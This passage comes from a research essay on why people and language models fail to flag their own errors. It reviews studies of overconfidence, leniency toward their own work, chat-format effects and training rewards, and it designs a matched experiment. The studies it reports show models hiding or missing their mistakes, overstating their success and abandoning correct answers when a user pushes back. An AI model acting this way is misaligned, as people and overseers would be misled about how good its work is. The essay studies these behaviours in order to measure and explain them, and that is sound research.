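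Answers about a model's general habits are even harder to check. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to habits such as inventing citations and promoting itself in 7 or 8 of its 40 answers about each habit, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so at most once in 40. The study counts these as false confessions, but some of Llama's admissions may have been true, because a model may occasionally invent a citation without being trained to.

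Asking the model for a verdict on each claim solves part of this problem, because researchers can compare every verdict with the facts and count both missed errors and false flags. But it also gives the model more chances to raise a false flag. Suppose a report contains ten claims, one of them wrong, and the model wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A researcher who checked only whether the model admitted any error would give it credit for those reports even when it had missed the real one.

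## Where people and models differ, and how to test it

Errors may go unreported because of fear, oversight, leniency, chat format or training rewards. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary who appears to have done the work, the consequences of admitting an error, whether the checker starts afresh, or how the question about errors is asked.

### Four changes that separate the explanations

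Suppose one group of people checks a faulty record they believe is their own, and another group checks the same record believing it is a colleague's. If fear keeps people quiet, the first group should flag fewer errors, but only when admitting them has bad consequences. If people are lenient towards their own work, the first group should flag fewer even when admitting errors has no bad consequences. If people fail to notice errors, both groups should flag about the same number. The existing evidence is indirect. Auditors in a blame climate said they would be more willing to report their own errors than a peer's.

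Leniency should make a model flag fewer errors only when it really produced the work and sees it in its own turn. Chat format should make it flag fewer errors in anything in its turn, including errors an experimenter put there. Khullar and colleagues found that another model's code usually got little or no extra leniency when it was placed in the rater's own turn, which favours the leniency explanation. Tsui found that models often didn't correct errors planted in their own turn, which favours the chat format explanation. These results may not conflict, since Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating and Tsui didn't ask for a check. But when Chen and colleagues did ask models to audit their reasoning, several still named more planted errors when the false claim also appeared outside that reasoning.

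Removing the penalty for admitting errors should lead people to flag more of the errors they were withholding, but not the errors they haven't noticed. Danish air traffic staff reported about three times as many losses of separation under a law that included immunity, while operators at the Dutch chemical plant reported few of their own errors despite a promise that nobody would be punished.

None of the explanations for why models fail to flag their errors depends on fear, so it is hard to predict what a penalty described in a prompt would do. It might discourage flags, or the model might treat it as a warning to check carefully. If the training explanation is right, the penalties that matter are the scores that earlier versions of the model received in training, and changing those scores should change what models report. OpenAI says that false claims fell after it rewarded models for admitting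 failure at impossible tasks.

Reviewing its work in a new conversation should help a model if the problem is leniency or the chat format, because the work no longer appears as the model's own message. It should help much less if the model can't find the error. Both happen. Ratings of code became more accurate in a new conversation, but the small models in Tsui's test corrected at most about a tenth of their own uncorrected mistakes when a user presented them. A new conversation could also help if training has taught the model to report success, since the new copy didn't do the work it is reporting on. We therefore can't tell from a better result in a new conversation whether leniency, the chat format or training caused the problem.

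A person can't start afresh in the same way, but researchers can disguise the person's work as somebody else's. People should then flag more errors if they had been lenient towards themselves. They should also flag more if they had been afraid of blame, because the blame now appears to fall on someone else. To separate these two explanations, researchers have to vary the penalty as well as the apparent author.

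Questioning is the hardest of the four to interpret. Frightened people would probably deny an error for as long as denial seemed likely to work, while people who had missed the error would probably admit it once someone showed it to them. A model that defended its own work would probably deny errors too, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its correct answers when a user flatly contradicted them.

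*Creativity or Brute Force* (2025) found the same readiness to agree in three models working on brainteasers. When shown a flawed solution beside a correct human one and asked to find the errors, the models acknowledged the mistake, located it and justified the correct solution more than 80% of the time. But when asked to "correct" the sound human solution using the flawed one, they very often did so. The typing experiments showed that people, too, sometimes confess to things they have not done. A test of how well questioning brings out errors therefore has to include correct work, so that agreement isn't counted as candour.

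### Confidence before and after a task

There appears to be no published study in which people and models were asked to flag errors in the same work under matched conditions. The closest studies compare how confident people and models are.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 164 people played a game like Pictionary, guessing what rough sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times. After five practice sketches with feedback, the players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed those 20 without feedback, rated their confidence in each guess, and estimated how many they had got right.

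| Average out of 20 | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand | 13.1 right | 13.2 right | 10.0 right |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 right | 16.1 right | 14.4 right |
| Actual result | 12.4 right | 12.5 right | 0.9 right |
| Errors implied by the later estimate | 7.1 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Errors actually made | 7.6 | 7.5 | 19.1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others by subtraction. On average, people's later estimates accounted for 94% of the errors they had made, ChatGPT's for about half, and Gemini's for 29%. These are totals, so they don't show whether people or models could have identified which guesses were wrong. Averaging also lets people who underestimated how well they did offset those who overestimated it. The typical person's estimate was off by 2.4 sketches in either direction, compared with 3.7 for ChatGPT.

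The ratings of single guesses had an AUROC of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, and neither model differed reliably from people. ChatGPT could evidently tell which of its guesses were doubtful about as well as people could, even though it greatly overestimated its total. Asking it about each guess would have produced more useful flags than asking how it had done overall.

Cash and colleagues think people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models lack such experience. People improved only slightly, with their average overestimate falling from 0.7 sketches to 0.5. Cash's illustration in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* shows a larger improvement, in which people predict 18, get 15 right and then estimate 16.

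The models may also have got worse because seeing their own answers made them more confident. They made their predictions straight after practice with feedback, but by the time they made their later estimates, the conversation also contained 20 of their own unmarked guesses. If so, ChatGPT's estimate should rise even if it has learned nothing. Researchers could test this by giving a new copy the same sketches and guesses, presented as another player's work. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* (2025) offers some support for the idea, reporting that models were significantly less overconfident about exam questions when researchers asked for their confidence and their answers separately.

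The Pictionary result doesn't hold for every task. When Cash and colleagues asked people and models to predict American football results and Oscar winners, the models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, and sometimes better. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and results for current ones could be quite different.

### Choice-supportive bias and commitment

Two biases can distort how people later judge their own decisions. Choice-supportive bias leads them to see an option more favourably, compared with the alternatives, because they chose it. Commitment bias leads them to put more into a failing course of action because they started it. A doctor who narrowly preferred one drug to another might later remember the choice as obvious and keep prescribing the drug after it has stopped working. Either bias could stop her from flagging an error even if she had no wish to hide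 it.

Kumaran and colleagues apply the first name to models because Gemma 3 12B kept its answer more often when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, the model was answering again without knowing what it had said, so some of its changes were only random variation. It is harder to explain by random variation why seeing the answer raised the model's confidence.

Khullar and colleagues tested for something closer to the human bias. They had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, choose one, and rate them all again. The models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen. Presenting any option as the answer might raise its rating, so the researchers also presented the other options as the model's choice and checked whether the rating rose more for the option the model had actually chosen.

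Ratings can diverge after a choice even when the choice has no effect. Suppose a model's ratings vary by about a point between attempts, and it rates two patches 6 each, though its averages over many attempts would be 6.5 and 5.5. It will usually choose the first patch, and its next ratings will differ by a point on average. The choice revealed a preference that the first ratings missed, but it looks as if the choice created that preference. Having a second copy rate the patches twice without choosing would show how much of the gap appears anyway.

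In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of a humanlike bias. They borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who agree to write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's view. They move less, or not at all, if somebody ordered them to write it, because the order explains why they wrote it.

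Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him on the basis of its broad knowledge. In the second of two experiments, with 900 conversations, they either demanded a particular essay or told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the average:

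| | Essay demanded | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After a negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the two | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. This effect barely changed after adjusting for Claude 3.5's scores of the essays' quality and positivity, so better essays didn't explain it. But three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that a simpler process may account for part of the gap, since a model that has just produced praise is likely to produce more.

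Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the simpler process is enough. They repeated the first experiment three times, with the user supplying the essay in some conversations. The ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model or the user had written it. A model can't be justifying its own action when the user wrote the essay, so this is strong evidence against dissonance as the explanation of the basic shift.

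The GPT-4o study is weaker evidence about choice, because the first experiment offered a choice every time and only the second compared offering a choice with giving an instruction. Cummins and colleagues note that small changes of wording can greatly alter a model's output, and offering a choice is one such change. Lehr agreed in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) that earlier praise should lead to later praise, but said this couldn't explain the larger effect under apparent choice. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adds that the original claim was only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and says that new data refute the criticism.

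To call a model's behaviour choice-supportive, researchers would have to show that the model rates an option higher after choosing it, and that the increase is larger than when the same text comes from a user or the model has no choice. The effect would also have to hold across several wordings of the offer. Even then, the term would describe only a pattern in the model's answers. In people, it comes with theories about discomfort and self-image, and these experiments don't test whether a model has either. For flagging, researchers would also need to show that the effect makes the model overlook errors, since a model could rate its choice higher and still report what was wrong with it.

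### What only one of them can do

Some of these experiments are possible only with models. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its first answer, then asked again in a way that left the model no memory of the answer or the measurement. They say this is impossible with people. In their experiments on models' names, Lehr and colleagues found that a model would even favour "Kingo", an invented rival, when told that this was its own name. They note that changing a person's identity like this would be neither ethical nor practical.

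Researchers can also move a model's work from one chat role to another without changing its wording, and ask a thousand copies of the model the same question to learn how often it flags a particular error. A person asked repeatedly would remember their first answer. However, the thousand answers are evidence about only that model.

People can still report an error after the task is over. A nurse may realise on the way home that she gave the wrong dose and ring the ward, while a model whose conversation has ended does nothing more unless somebody restarts it. The nurse also knows she could lose her job, which may affect what she reports. A hospital can't discipline a model, and although its developers can train the next version on what went wrong, that changes later behaviour without penalising the first model. So even if the nurse and the model flag the same share of their errors, a promise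 of immunity might lead her to report more and have no effect on the model.

### A matched experiment

A fair comparison needs a task that both people and models can do. Suppose participants work out 40 drug doses from patients' weights and a dosing table. A week later, researchers give each participant a typed record of 40 doses, including ten that they have deliberately made wrong. They tell half the participants that the record is their own work and the other half that it is another participant's. They ask everyone, in the same neutral words, to mark each dose as right or possibly wrong.

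The researchers also vary the penalty. In one condition, the supposed author of the record loses £1 of a bonus for every wrong entry the checker marks. The researchers audit one record in ten, and the author of an audited record loses £2 for every wrong entry the checker left unmarked. An error therefore costs the author £1 if the checker marks it and an average of 0.10 × £2 = 20p if the checker doesn't. In the other condition, authors keep their bonuses whatever happens.

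For a model, the record appears either in its own earlier turn or in a user's message, and the request either mentions the penalty or doesn't. Since a model has no bonus to lose, mentioning the penalty tests only how it responds to a description of one.

The wrong doses must be identical in every condition. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model checked its own wrong answers and three kinds of substitute for each of 1,929 questions: a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one and the answer to a different question. The model's verdicts depended on how plausible the answer was, not only on whether the model had produced it. If a model's own errors are more plausible than planted ones, researchers who don't control for plausibility will mistake its effect for favouritism. The researchers should also adjust the difficulty until people and models each flag about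 60% of the errors in other people's work when there is no penalty, because a hard task can make anyone look overconfident.

Planted errors aren't the participants' own, and models' leniency may depend on the work being their own. The researchers should therefore keep the mistakes that participants and models made when they first worked out the doses, and show each one to its author and to someone else. Models would see their own mistakes in the original conversation and in a new one.

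It would help to know what people noticed as well as what they marked. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes how researchers infer rats' confidence from how long the rats wait for a reward. Similarly, a person who lingers over a wrong dose and then marks it as right may have had doubts. For a model, researchers can look at the probability it gave to "possibly wrong" before it answered "right". Neither measure proves that a checker noticed an error, since people also linger over correct entries that are hard to read.

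The researchers would have to question the checkers last, because an accusation could affect everything after it. They would tell each checker that certain entries look wrong, when half of those entries are actually correct, and count true and false admissions separately.

### How many errors the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in flagging from 60% to 45%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. For independent errors, the number needed in each of two groups is

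n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² = 170.1

which rounds up to 171. The first bracket holds the standard values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

That would mean 171 people per group with one error each. Giving each person ten errors reduces the number of people needed, but the ten answers are not independent, because careful people catch more errors than careless ones. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the total number of errors must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

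| What the researchers want to detect | Independent errors per group | People per group, ten errors each |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging is 45% in one group and 60% in another | 171 | 48 |
| The penalty lowers flagging of people's own errors from 60% to 45% but leaves flagging of others' errors at 60% | 338 | 95 |

The second question needs four groups, so 380 people in all. It needs more people per group because it compares two differences, each with its own random error.

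Testing a model takes fewer problems than testing people, because new copies of the model can check the same error both as their own and as someone else's. If a model flags 20% of the errors only when they appear as someone else's and 5% only when they appear as its own, about 85 problems are enough. The problems need to be different, because repeating one would show only how the model handles that one.

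With 171 independent errors per group, the margin of error on the difference in flagging rates is about 10 percentage points either way. If the observed rates were equal, a true fall of 15 points would be unlikely, but a fall of 5 points could easily have been missed. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take 1,531 errors per group.

### Results that would count against each explanation

In people, the explanations predict different patterns across the four groups. The percentages are illustrative:

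| If people mainly | Own work, penalty | Own work, no penalty | Other's work, penalty | Other's work, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect themselves | 45% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Protect whoever made the error | 45% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Judge their own work leniently | 45% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Fail to notice errors | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If people flag no more of their own errors after the penalty is removed, fear is probably not what stops them from reporting errors in this task. If they flag their own and other people's errors equally often without a penalty, that counts against leniency toward their own errors. If they flag many more of their own errors after the penalty is removed, that counts against failure to notice as the main cause, provided that they did not also search harder.

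The results would apply most directly to small, certain losses of money. A nurse who fears for her career may not report an error, even if a participant who stands to lose £1 would.

For models, the useful comparison is between real and planted errors:

| If the main cause is | Model's real error, own turn | Same error, user's turn | Planted error, own turn | Same error, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
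| Leniency towards its own work | 45% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chat format | 45% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Inability to find the error | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If a model flagged its real errors as often in its own turn as in a user's message, that would be evidence against leniency. If it flagged planted errors equally often in both places, that would be evidence against the chat format as the explanation. If it rarely flagged real errors in either place but often flagged planted ones, the most likely reason would be that its own errors are harder for it to find.

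None of these conditions tests the effect of training rewards, because every copy of the model has had the same training. To test that effect, researchers would have to train two versions of one model on the same tasks, reward only one for admitting failures, and compare their reports on new work that each could have finished. If both versions left out the same share of their failures, the rewards would probably not be the cause. Developers could run this test on their largest models, and outside researchers could run it on smaller open ones.
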